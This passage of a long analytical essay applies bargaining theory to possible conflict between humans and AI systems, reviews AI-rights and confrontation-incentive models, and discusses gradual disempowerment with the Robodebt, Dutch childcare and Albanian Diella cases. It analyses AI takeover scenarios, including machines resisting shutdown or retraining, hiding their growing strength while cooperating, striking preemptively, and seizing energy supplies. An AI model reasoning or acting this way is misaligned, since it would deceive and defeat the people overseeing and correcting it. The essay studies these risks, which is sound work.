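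More capable AI would not necessarily remove these difficulties. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that such bargaining failures come from incentives, so greater skill may not prevent them. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) constructs a game in which an AI system's knowledge leaves a defender worse off than having no AI at all. The system learns something about the defender and cannot credibly promise not to reveal it to an attacker.

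A cap on capabilities addresses the commitment problem more directly. Powell shows that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting. In the ten-year example, the value of war to the machine rises by 4.1, from 3.9 to 8.0, while the two sides save only 0.25 by not fighting.

Suppose a cap slowed the change, and the humans' chance of winning fell by five percentage points a year, from 0.6 in year one to 0.15 in year ten. In the first year, war would still be worth 5.85 to humans, but peace could now be worth up to 1 + 9 × 0.55 + 0.1 = 6.05. Humans could take the whole prize in year one and a smaller share each year after that, for a total of about 5.95. The machine would get about 4.05, which is also more than it would get from war, and neither side would gain by breaking the arrangement in any year. With these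 numbers, peace can last only if the humans' chance falls by no more than about seven points in the first year.

The cap preserves peace, but the humans' share still falls to 0.15 by year ten. It also has to be enforced against a machine that would gain by growing faster and against developers who might profit from letting it. Fearon notes that a rising power can have reason to limit its own strength, because doing so may prevent an attack. This gives the machine a reason to accept a cap, but only while people can still attack it and can tell whether it is exceeding the cap.

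Making AI systems more like humans could bring the two sides' estimates closer and supply the missing focal points. Goldstein suggests separating civilian from military AI, giving AI systems bodies, and perhaps creating an AI state in a place such as Antarctica. He also borrows the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal that rivals publish price lists for destruction. Each human city might be matched with a cluster of computers, so that each side would know what it would lose by attacking.

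Similar minds still misjudge each other, as the American planners of the Bay of Pigs invasion misjudged Cuba. Fearon argues that rational parties disagree about their chances of winning because they have different information. Machines that reasoned like people could still keep secrets. Losses might also be unequal, since an AI system with copies elsewhere might lose little when its cluster was destroyed, while a destroyed city could not be restored from a backup. Designing machines to be more like humans might also lead them to compete for rank, which sceptics expect machines not to do.

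Territory would give AI systems something to lose, but also a base to fight from. Concessions to a rival that cannot commit to staying peaceful may only make it a bigger threat. Baliga and Sjöström call this kind of problem Ethelred's trap, after the English king who tried to buy off Danish invaders.

The same problem affects the proposal to bring AI systems into democratic politics, either as citizens of existing countries or in a democratic state of their own. Goldstein relies on the finding that democracies almost never fight each other, but that pattern comes from human countries, whose voters pay for wars and sometimes die in them. A system that could run a million copies of itself might win any election in which each copy had a vote. If the copies couldn't vote, citizenship would give the system less reason to be loyal. Votes are also a form of power, so granting them would strengthen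 the system's position in every later dispute. Goldstein also suggests property and contract rights for AI systems, which would give both sides more to lose from a war.

### Would there be a contest at all?

A common objection is that a superintelligence would have no more reason to bargain with humans than humans have to bargain with ants. Goldstein accepts this and restricts his argument to the "wide 'middle'" of AI capabilities, where neither side could easily crush the other. The model supports the restriction. If humans had a 0.01 chance of winning and war cost the machine 0.01, it would concede at most 0.02. Both sides would still prefer some deal to war, but for humans that deal would be little better than defeat.

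The objection is convincing about what happens after a superintelligence exists, but it implies that the period before then is more dangerous, because people who expect to be helpless in a few years have a strong reason to fight while they can still win. Much then depends on the length of the middle period, when the two sides can bargain. Over ten years they could adjust their bargain repeatedly, but if the period lasted a few weeks, people might not realize that they could bargain until it was over.

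Even a very unequal bargain could be worth having if machines made the world's economy much larger. If it grew a hundredfold, 2 per cent of it would be twice what people have now, provided the machine kept its word. People could also get a larger share if a machine almost certain to win still needed them to run its power stations and chip factories, because it would then lose more by going to war. If c_M were 0.3 instead of 0.01, the machine would concede up to 0.31. This is Butler's argument about livestock in numerical form, and like his it fails once the machines no longer need people.

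### Divided sides and mixed coalitions

AI systems are also not a single party. Thousands of them, built by rival companies for different purposes, might have no more in common with each other than with people. Goldstein replies that they could learn to act together in stages, starting with strikes at the companies that use them, then pooled funds, mutual protection and eventually taxes. He adds that they would not need a government to fight. Most wars today are civil wars, and poorly coordinated groups can wage a guerrilla campaign.

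The agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated, but they were working on the same test for the same company. Uniting competing systems behind a long war would be far harder.

Division among AI systems doesn't clearly make war less likely. It makes a joint attack harder to organize, but also makes a settlement harder to reach, because nobody can commit all the systems to it. Powell describes a case in which factions within one country cannot commit to a division of power among themselves, and the country fights a war it would have avoided as a single actor. Humans have this problem too. A government that promised not to attack an AI system could not easily bind its successors, let alone other countries.

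Because humans and machines are each divided, a war might set one country and its AI systems against another country and its own, rather than humans against machines. People might also fight each other over whether to build such machines, as the AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted. The commitment problem would then arise between humans. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines why other countries might disbelieve American promises if powerful AI gave the United States a decisive advantage. The gains from exploiting the advantage could outweigh any penalty for breaking the promises, and so much power might change what American leaders wanted. A rival that disbelieved the promises could attack American data centres even if no machine had any ambitions.

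Bargaining theory therefore also applies to wars between mixed coalitions, though these are no longer contests between two species. People could still lose control of their machines in such wars. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) investigates whether even wars that are not between great powers might increase the harm from loss of control, for example by shortening decision times and eroding norms. An army that must respond within seconds has a reason to let its AI systems decide, and if both armies do this, machines gain authority whichever side wins.

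### A machine that waits

A machine that expects to grow stronger might avoid war by waiting. In the ten-year example, the value to the machine of fighting rises from 3.9 to 8.0 if it does nothing for a year, so it has no reason to start a war early and a good reason to hide how strong it will become. If people believed that their chance of winning would stay at 0.6, they might accept 0.6 of the prize in year one. After that, they could get at most another 1.0, for a total of 1.6, compared with the 5.85 they could have expected from fighting at the start.

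Patience would thus make war less likely but leave humans much worse off. Waiting also makes sense only if the machine that waits is the one that will grow stronger. A system that its developers plan to replace in six months will soon lose its power, and its successor may have different goals, so it might act early even if it would probably fail.

Goldstein observes that a rising power may also strike first because it expects a preventive attack. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models this as a game in which humans choose between trusting a machine and trying to shut it down, and the machine chooses between cooperating and fighting. If the machine would gain by seizing control, the only stable outcome is conflict. It gains more if it expects an imminent human attack, so preparing to strike a machine that is willing to wait could give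 it a reason to act sooner.

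## Whether humans and machines could keep a peace

Humans and a machine could live at peace if each would fight only because it expected the other to attack. For the peace to last, each side would have to gain more from it than from striking first, and believe that the other did too. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, who predicts that such wars would be hard to avoid, think the law could create these conditions by giving machines some of the rights that companies have.

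### Why both sides attack

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026; first version 2024) starts from current law, under which an AI system has no rights and belongs to the company that made it. Suppose the system's goals overlap with the company's by 40 per cent, and a replacement's would overlap by 80 per cent. The company then does best to switch the system off, and a system that can foresee this has a reason to resist. It also has a reason to disable the police, the courts and perhaps the army, because they would side with the owner. The company keeps the benefit of the replacement, while everyone shares the risk of retaliation.

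They turn this into a game between humans and a machine of roughly human ability. Each side either attacks, which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignores the other and pursues its own aims. Switching the machine off or retraining it counts as an attack. The first number in each pair is the human payoff:

| | Machine attacks | Machine ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
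| Humans ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, humans and the machine each choose whether to attack or ignore the other. Humans can raise their payoff from 3,000 to 5,000 by attacking a machine that ignores them. If the machine attacks, fighting back gets them 1,000 instead of nothing. Since humans do better by attacking in both cases, and so does the machine, both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

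The result depends on how the payoffs compare. If a lone attack were worth only 2,500, perhaps because it would wreck power grids that both sides rely on, neither side would want to break a peace worth 3,000. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit the situation. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape, which makes it more useful for testing a remedy than for predicting what will happen.

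Threatening the machine with punishment would not help, because it already expects to be switched off. A legal right not to be deleted might help. Suppose the right made obedience worth 1,500 to the machine and left humans with 3,500 from its work. The machine would prefer this to a war worth 1,000, and humans would prefer it to leaving the machine alone for 3,000. But if a lone attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would not be enough to give the machine more than 1,000 and leave humans more than 3,000. Humans would also lose whatever the machine gained from the right, so the machine would expect them to withdraw it when it became inconvenient.

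### Peace through trade

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. A contract lets two parties trade even though each would like to cheat. In their example, a buyer and a seller get 3 each from an honest exchange. Without courts, either could get 5 by cheating an honest partner, so neither risks the deal. If a court can make a cheater pay damages, cheating brings only 2, so both keep their word.

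People and machines could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because a machine that broke it by destroying humanity would leave no court to hear the case. But they could make small contracts. For example, a machine might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. Each exchange would give each side a payoff of 3, and an attack would end all future exchanges. After 1,667 exchanges, each side would have 5,001, slightly more than it could get from a successful surprise attack.

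In this sum, a trade years from now is worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say discounting the future would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but that is true only of patient traders. If each trade counts for 0.1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, and attacking for 5,000 is better. Trading is better than attacking only if the loss of value per trade is below 0.06 per cent. For a machine that trades once a day, this means valuing a trade a year from now at 80 per cent or more of today's. A small chance in each period that humans will switch the machine off has the same effect as impatience.

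The number of trades also has to be open-ended. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, each would have a reason to attack then, and so a reason to attack just before the other did.

Trade worth more than 5,000 makes peace possible but does not guarantee it. Mutual attack remains a stable outcome, because a side that expects to be attacked gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. The more trade is worth, the less trust peace requires. If trade is worth 5,001 in total, a side should trade only if it thinks the other is at least 99.9 per cent likely to do so. That threshold falls to 50 per cent at 6,000 and 17 per cent at 10,000. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would also help here, by showing the machine that humans intended to trade.

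There is evidence that trade promotes peace between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomized trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general idea, but neither side in these cases could copy itself or expect to stop needing the other, as AIs might.

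### The confrontation incentive

The risk of being switched off is central to *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, a preprint from January 2026. It defines a machine's confrontation incentive, Δ, as what the machine expects from seizing control now minus what it expects from cooperating:

Δ = [γr/(1 − γ) − C] − r/[1 − γ(1 − p)]

The machine receives a reward r in each period that it runs. It values a reward one period away at a fraction γ of the same reward now. If it cooperates, humans shut it down with probability p in each period. If it seizes control, it loses C once, along with the current period's reward, but humans can no longer shut it down.

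Suppose r is 1, γ is 0.99, p is 1 per cent and C is 1. Seizing control is worth 99 − 1 = 98 and cooperating is worth about 50, so Δ is about 48. The machine would seize control even if it had to give up 48 periods' worth of reward to do so. A less patient machine, with γ at 0.9, would give up no more than 3.7 periods' worth, even if the chance of shutdown were 10 per cent.

By the preprint's criterion, a stable peace is possible only if Δ is negative. If Δ is positive, a machine that humans trust does better by attacking, so humans who understand this will try to shut it down first. If Δ is zero, the machine has no reason to prefer attacking or keeping the peace, and the proof, labeled informal in the preprint, assumes that humans would not take the chance. If Δ is negative, peace is possible but still depends on each side trusting the other.

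This result depends on several assumptions, perhaps the most important being that a takeover always succeeds. In the example above, if a failed attempt left the machine with nothing, the machine would need at least a 52 per cent chance of success to prefer attacking. The model also assumes one machine and one united human side, each knowing the other's incentives. The preprint argues that checking whether Δ is negative for a complex system may be computationally infeasible.

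The chance of shutdown is also fixed, although people could change it. In the example, Δ becomes negative once the chance falls from one in 100 per period to about one in 5,000. People could therefore make peace more attractive to the machine by almost never using the off switch, but they would give up much of their ability to correct it.

Trade could also lower Δ. The preprint assumes that the machine earns the same whether or not it takes over. If trade with people roughly doubled the machine's income in each period, and attacking would end that extra income, cooperation would be worth slightly more than seizing control. But a machine that could take everything people own might earn more after a takeover, and trade would then have to bring it even more. Either way, people must have something to sell that the machine cannot get more cheaply by itself.

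### When trade does not pay a living wage

Salib and Goldstein argue that even if machines became better than people at every kind of work, people could still have a comparative advantage, meaning that they would give up less than a machine would by spending time on a particular task. They describe a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. Doing so would cost her $500 in lost billings, so she gains by paying a slower accountant $300.

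They apply this to a machine whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. Suppose it can use 10 kilowatt-hours of energy either to maintain one server rack or to find 100 primes. In a day, a person can either maintain one rack or find one prime. The machine gives up 100 primes for each rack it maintains, while the person gives up one, so both can gain if the person maintains the racks.

If the machine pays 8 kWh for the day's work, it saves 2 kWh, enough to find 20 more primes. The person has 8 kWh instead of a prime that nobody will buy. Both sides gain from the trade, but if a person needs 30 kWh a day for food, heat and shelter, the worker still can't live on it.

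More capable machines would not necessarily offer people more for their work. If the machine learned to find 200 primes with 10 kWh instead of 100, the person's work would be worth twice as many primes to it, but still only 10 kWh. Salib and Goldstein argue that bargains with people tend to become more valuable as machines improve, because a machine has better uses for its time and resources. That is right when the machine measures value in primes, but people need energy for food and heat.

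Salib and Goldstein recognize the danger when machines are short of something that people need to survive. A machine short of energy, they write, would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". A machine short of computer chips would have more reason to hire people, because people can live without chips. Suppose that maintaining a rack also takes two hours of chip time. All the figures below are in kWh per day:

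| | Chips scarce | Chips plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| Energy the machine would use to do the job | 10 | 10 |
| Value to the machine of two hours of chip time | 100 | 10 |
| Most it would pay a person for the job | 110 | 20 |
| Cost of living for one person | 30 | 230 |

When chips are scarce, the machine can pay a worker well over the cost of living, though competition between workers might push the wage down. As it builds more chips, it saves less by hiring people and needs more electricity. If the field that feeds one person could produce 200 kWh a day under solar panels, anyone who wanted to keep farming it would have to match what the machine would pay for it. That would raise the cost of living from 30 to 230 kWh a day, while the most a worker can earn falls to 20.

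Salib and Goldstein suggest that a powerful machine might end the energy shortage by building fusion reactors. This would help workers if chips remained harder to produce than electricity. But a machine that could build fusion reactors might also be able to build chip factories.

The rent from one such field, 200 kWh a day, would not cover the new cost of living. Someone who owned two could live on the rent, even though their labour was worth almost nothing. But the machine would gain by taking the land and paying no rent, and losing the owner's labour would do little to deter it.

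### Promises that only machines could make

Machines might be able to bind themselves in ways that human governments cannot. An AI system might program itself to keep a promise to share power, then show its code to the other side. Two systems could each run a program that kept the peace only if the other's program would do the same, so neither would have to trust the other's good intentions.

If people could inspect a machine's code to confirm that it would keep a promise of peace, this could solve the commitment problem that leads them to attack a machine before it grows stronger. But they would have to know that the code they inspected was the code that was running, that no copy existed without the promise, and that the machine would not build a successor free of it. Today's AI systems make this difficult, because their behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training rather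 than from rules that a person can read. Machines might be able to check each other where people could not, and could then make firmer alliances among themselves than with humans.

The same ability would make threats more believable. In the first example of Fearon's model of war, humans expected 0.45 of the prize from fighting and the machine expected 0.30. If the machine bound itself to fight unless it received 0.54, humans would do better to accept the remaining 0.46. If humans bound themselves first and demanded 0.69, the machine would do better to accept 0.31.

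Each side therefore has a reason to commit itself before it finds out what the other has done. If both do so, their demands add up to 1.23, which is more than there is to divide. They would then fight a war that neither wanted, because each had made itself unable to back down.

A careful negotiator could include an exception under which, if both sides had committed themselves, each would drop its demand and take a fair share instead. But humans might consider 0.6 fair because it matches their chance of winning, while the machine might insist on half. Those shares add up to 1.1, more than the whole, so the exception fails unless the two sides also agree on how to handle disagreements about fairness.

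People can make some automatic commitments too. Salib and Goldstein mention a system that would destroy resources valuable to AI if machines took over, similar to the Russian system reportedly designed to launch nuclear weapons even if Russia's leaders were dead. Machines would then gain less from attacking, but a false alarm could destroy those resources in peacetime. Machines would also have a reason to disable the system before attacking.

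### Many parties and a widening gap

Treating humanity and AI as two players who meet once leaves out a great deal. Salib and Goldstein's model of trade does allow repeated dealings. They defend using a single machine player because copies with identical goals could act as one. That is plausible, but humans are harder to treat as one player. A government might honour a machine's contracts while a company secretly tried to retrain it, and the machine might not be able to tell whether the government supported the attack.

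The January preprint conjectures that, among several machines with different goals, a single one with something to gain from a takeover could draw all the others into conflict. But machines that owned property would have something to lose from a war and might help people stop it. Neither model shows which effect would be stronger.

Another objection is that rights could speed up gradual disempowerment. A machine that can earn and keep money can buy computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would deny machines any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep comprehensive secrets. They would also let the law stop recognizing a machine's property and contracts if it used its wealth to become more dangerous. They take no firm position on whether machines should vote.

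They conclude that such rights, where they make any difference, are more likely to prevent conflict than cause it. Even if that is correct, it does not fully answer the objection, because people can lose influence without any conflict. A machine could buy farmland, newspapers and the best lawyers through valid contracts without breaking the peace.

Enforcement becomes harder as the machines grow stronger. A court can order a machine to pay damages, but someone has to be able to make it pay. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade and the losses of war would restrain all but an extremely powerful machine, one that could win with almost no losses before people could even destroy their own resources. However, a machine could stop honouring particular contracts long before it could win a war so easily. People would then have to choose between accepting a series of small breaches and starting a war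 they expected to lose.

Machines that traded with one another might want to keep the courts running, and human property might survive because attacking it would make every owner feel less secure. But machines could create a separate legal system for themselves. Human property would be safe only if the machines would lose more than they gained by excluding people, or if they had some lasting goodwill towards people.

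In *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, Mossakowski and Grass (2026) argue that trying to control AI permanently could provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent. They compare raising an AI to raising a child. People would gradually reduce their control until the AI became an independent "subject" they negotiated with. Such a subject would pursue its own goals, reason about right and wrong, and have direct knowledge of its own thoughts.

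The confrontation model partly supports their argument, because a machine that faces less risk of shutdown has less reason to seize control. Mossakowski and Grass also use alternatives to the usual assumption that each player maximizes its own payoff. One is the Berge equilibrium, in which each player's choice is the best one for the other player. Mutual peace is a Berge equilibrium in Salib and Goldstein's first game, because each side receives a payoff of 3,000 if the other leaves it alone and nothing if the other attacks.

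A machine would choose peace for that reason only if it cared what happened to people, and people would need to know that it did before giving up control. Mossakowski and Grass propose signs to help judge whether an AI has become a subject, such as consistent cooperation in varied situations and the way it handles unfamiliar moral dilemmas. These signs would not settle whether it cared about people, because a machine waiting until it was strong enough to attack would also have a reason to cooperate consistently.

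## How authority can pass to machines without a fight

People could stay at peace with machines and still lose the power to decide how they live. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen in small steps, even if no machine tried to seize power and each one did roughly what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. One is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other, which they think may matter more, is that these systems have always needed people. Companies need workers and customers, ideas need someone to repeat them, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. This need is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. If AI can do what people do, these systems will no longer need people,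 and people will lose much of their ability to steer them.

### Work and wages

Household spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, and workers have received about 60 per cent of the country's income for over a century. People spend their wages on what they want, so companies make those things. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving, and people moved into other work. An AI system that could also learn that other work would leave them fewer jobs to move into.

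A company that insisted on human approval for every purchase would lose business to a competitor whose system decided in seconds. Expectations would also speed up automation. If students avoid a profession because they expect AI to do the work in five years, employers will find fewer skilled people to hire and have another reason to automate.

Wages might be a poor warning that machines are displacing workers. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, pay rises at first and then collapses before machines can do every task. Afterwards, people might live well on dividends or state payments while most of the economy served purposes other than theirs. In a worse outcome, machines would outbid people for land and energy, for example by taking a field for solar panels.

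### Attention and belief

Until now, ideas have needed human followers, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. That limit is weaker now that AI systems can also spread ideas by writing, recommending and summarizing. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile and occasionally hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, and the posts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce a similar persona in unrelated models.

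This is weak evidence of a culture escaping human influence, because the harm was small and people spread the story because it interested them. The political danger is easier to see. Politicians compete for people's attention because opinions decide elections. If people got most of their news, advice and company from AI systems, those systems would help shape their political opinions, even though people could still vote as they wished.

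### What citizens and soldiers can still refuse

Suppose a state raises 100 billion a year, 70 billion of it from taxes on work. If half the workforce stopped working for three months, the state would lose 70 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 8.75 billion. Now suppose AI companies do most of the work and pay most of the tax, and only 10 billion comes from taxes on human work. The same strike would cost the state 1.25 billion. It would also cause less disruption, because the trains, hospitals and tax office would keep running.

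The government would also have less reason to look after its people. In the first case, a school programme that cost 5 billion a year and raised pay by 10 per cent would bring in about 7 billion in extra tax, so even a government that cared nothing for the pupils would pay for it. In the second case, the same programme would bring in about 1 billion. Kulveit and colleagues think the need for educated workers and willing soldiers helped push states to build schools and extend political rights.

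Citizens could become much richer and still have less influence. If the state's revenue grew tenfold and a tenth of it came from work, that tenth would be 100 billion, more than the state once collected from work. A strike would then cost the state 12.5 billion, but that would be only 1.25 per cent of its budget, compared with 8.75 per cent originally.

Most of the leverage would pass to whoever could withhold the other 90 per cent. At first this would probably be the owners of a few AI companies, who could threaten to move abroad. If the owners left all the important decisions to their systems, the state would have to accept terms that suited those systems to keep them working.

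Even if citizens kept their votes, they could remove a government only if officials, police and soldiers accepted the result, so the value of a vote depends partly on who staffs the army. Suppose a ruler who has lost an election needs 50,000 soldiers to hold the capital. If a third of them refuse, he can't hold it. With armed drones he might need only 200 technicians, and he could offer each of them 250 times a soldier's pay without spending more. If the drones needed no technicians, he could hold the capital without any soldier or technician agreeing to help.

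Engineers could build drones that refuse unlawful orders, and these might refuse more reliably than frightened conscripts. The protection would then depend on who wrote the rules and whether the ruler could change them.

Rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, are a partial precedent. They need little tax from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison, though its claim that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is doubtful. Rentier states can treat citizens generously while giving them little say. But oil does not always undermine democracy, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

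### How one loss speeds another

A company that replaces its workers has more money to lobby against limits on automation. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its wealth to influence governments and public attitudes.

Remedies can also shift the problem from one part of society to another. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* urges governments to tax AI while they still have a reason to care about citizens. The revenue could replace lost wages, but people would then depend on the state for their income, and the state would depend on AI for its revenue. Giving the state more power to regulate AI-made media would protect people from manipulation, but it would also give officials more control over what citizens read.

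This argument suggests which way authority will shift, but not how fast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stalled when taxes on work still made up 35 per cent of revenue, the three-month strike would cost the state about 4.4 billion, which it could hardly ignore. Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track the change, for example by measuring AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make.

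### Why human oversight can become a formality

Many laws and company policies require a human to approve a machine's decisions. This safeguard can fail even if the machine never tries to evade control the way the agents of July 2026 did.

Suppose a benefits system decides 20,000 claims a day and ten officials must approve them. In an eight-hour day, each official would have 14.4 seconds per claim. If they spent 24 minutes per claim, they would get through 200, or 1 per cent of the day's claims. If the system were wrong in 2 per cent of cases, it would make 400 mistakes a day, and a random sample of 200 claims would contain about four of them.

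Hiring more officials would help, but it would be expensive, and an office with competitors would fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI work to become too fast, extensive and complex for people to supervise closely, and suggest that any review may depend on more AI. Human reviewers may also lose the ability to do the work themselves, as the city's finance department did.

Accepting the machine's advice can be sensible in each case and still defeat the purpose of human review. If a system is wrong 2 per cent of the time, an official who approves all its decisions is also wrong 2 per cent of the time. A colleague who catches half of its mistakes but overrules 3 per cent of its correct decisions is wrong almost 4 per cent of the time. A manager who compared their records would tell the colleague to stop overruling the system. But the office needs a reviewer mainly for when the system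 gets thousands of people's cases wrong at once, and by then nobody is in the habit of objecting.

People can defer to a machine without losing power to it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI language models in practice, treats deference as harmless unless it distorts people's view of reality or leads them to judgements that are not really their own. A patient who follows a machine's correct advice about a drug has lost nothing. But if an official whose job is to check the machine's advice always defers to it, the advice goes unchecked.

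### Robodebt

Between about 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The scheme took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging made it look as if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when she had truthfully reported earning nothing. The government would then demand that she repay benefits she had been entitled to.

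Australia's illegal Robodebt scheme affected more than 440,000 people, according to The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*, though other counts range from 400,000 to nearly 500,000. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports that the scheme recovered A$1.76 billion with "little to no human oversight". A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, linked at least three suicides to the scheme.

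Robodebt also left it to people to prove the machine wrong. SBS's *Отчет Королевской комиссии по схеме Robodebt* reports that Nicole Hibberd-Smith, who had gone on benefits after her husband died, received a demand for A$3,000. She tried to reach a legal centre, found a long waiting list, and borrowed the money to pay.

Victims and a law firm brought a class action in 2019. The government stopped the scheme that year, and a federal court ruled it unlawful. The case was settled in 2020, but the royal commission later uncovered new evidence, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. This brought total refunds and compensation to about A$2.4 billion, more than the A$1.7 billion the scheme was supposed to recover.

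The Robodebt program did simple arithmetic and had no aims of its own. People chose the method, and The Independent reports that the royal commission found officials had kept using it despite knowing it was unlawful. Automation let them apply one mistake to hundreds of thousands of people without an official reviewing and signing each case. It also made blame harder to assign. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*, an opinion piece, criticises a later anti-corruption inquiry for hearing its 39 witnesses in private and all but exonerating two of the most senior figures.

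### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly reclaimed childcare benefits from tens of thousands of parents. A program that scored claims for risk helped determine whom officials investigated. Officials then applied the law so harshly that a family could lose a whole year's benefit over a small mistake or a missing document. Much of the harm therefore came from human decisions, though the program influenced which families were harmed.

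De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* describes one mother from whom the authority reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 over eight benefit years, part of it justifiably. The authority deducted the debts from her other benefits and later from her wages, leaving her €1,359 a month out of a gross salary of about €3,718. She said she lost her home twice.

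The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, but undoing the decisions has taken much longer. By March 2026, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026), 69,000 people had applied for redress and the state had recognised more than 43,000 as victims. It had repaid what it wrongly took from them, and they had received just over €40,000 each on average. About 9,000 parents were still waiting for a commission to assess their further losses, which would have taken another fifteen years at its usual pace. The government asked these parents to use quicker procedures instead.

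Children, as well as parents, may have claims. In a set of parliamentary questions, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked about a ruling of 25 November 2026 that made the state liable for harm to one victim's children.

Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton* cites the newspaper NRC's report that thousands of parents may have received compensation in error. For years officials had assumed that the authority stopped these parents' benefits without warning, and it was 2025 before auditors examined its records of the letters it had sent. Once an office no longer knows why it made a decision, people may be able to reverse it only roughly.

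### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave a cabinet post to Diella, an AI system that had begun as a chatbot on the government's website. He wanted it to clean up the state's buying of goods and services. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026) quotes him promising tenders completely free of corruption in what he has called "a country of cousins". But he also said the government was not delegating final decisions to Diella.

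A year later it was still unclear whether Diella had any role in tenders. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026) reports that the head of the procurement agency called the project "still in development" and said its technical specifications had only just been drawn up. Diella has no staff, budget or building, and the government never named a person legally responsible for its decisions. The opposition has taken that question to the Constitutional Court.

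Prosecutors are investigating the agency that built and runs Diella. They accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes, and the agency's director has been under house arrest. ABC Color found no sign that anyone had used Diella itself for wrongdoing.

Minister Diella has continued to make appearances. Kalemi (2026) reported in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* that Diella presented a new model of centralised procurement on 17 November 2026. The date when AI will begin to take part in procurement is uncertain. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* (2026) gives the economy minister's target as autumn of the following year, while the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026) puts the start "within autumn".

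On the evidence so far, Diella governs nothing. Robodebt had far more power over people's lives, though it had no title or face. Diella shows why a government might want to give a machine authority, since a machine has no relatives to favour. The weakness in that reasoning is that the people who run the machine can change what it does to favour their own relatives.

### Whether owners and voters could keep control

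People often delegate decisions and later take them back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that they usually keep ways to change the objectives, the rules and who is in charge, so depending on a system need not mean losing power to it. It defines people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and cannot realistically regain it, which was not the case for the Australian or Dutch victims.

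Robodebt counts against part of the gradual disempowerment argument. Many of its victims were among the poorest people in the country, and a strike by them would have put very little pressure on the government. They won anyway, through lawyers, a court and a public inquiry. Legal rights can therefore protect people who have almost no economic leverage. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that the victims had allies whom the state needed, and that AI might one day do the work of lawyers and judges too.

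However, both affairs ended because the decisions visibly hurt people and broke the law. A system that decided claims quickly and fairly would give nobody a reason to sue, and the office would gradually dismiss the people who could replace it. Gradual disempowerment would come mostly from systems like that, so the reversal of two bad schemes is weak evidence that people would reverse a good one. A system that ran the whole benefits office would also be much harder to stop than Robodebt, which Australia could end without interrupting anyone's benefits.

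Owning shares in AI companies might also protect people, because shareholders would receive the profits and could dismiss managers who gave the machines too much freedom. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's argument that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its capital. The comparison is imperfect, because most landowners did not own the factories that produced the new wealth, whereas shareholders would own part of the new source of wealth. But shares protect only the people who own them, and state ownership would not necessarily protect everyone else. Albania's state owns Diella, and the officials it put in charge of the system are now accused of corruption.

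Voters could demand laws that keep humans in charge of critical decisions or stop AI systems from owning property. Kulveit and colleagues support such laws but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a law costs companies and governments, the more they gain by getting round it, and a country that obeyed strictly could fall behind one that did not. Robodebt supports that worry, because the government ran an unlawful scheme for about four years in the hope of saving money, although a court could still stop it.

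## The case for accepting machine government

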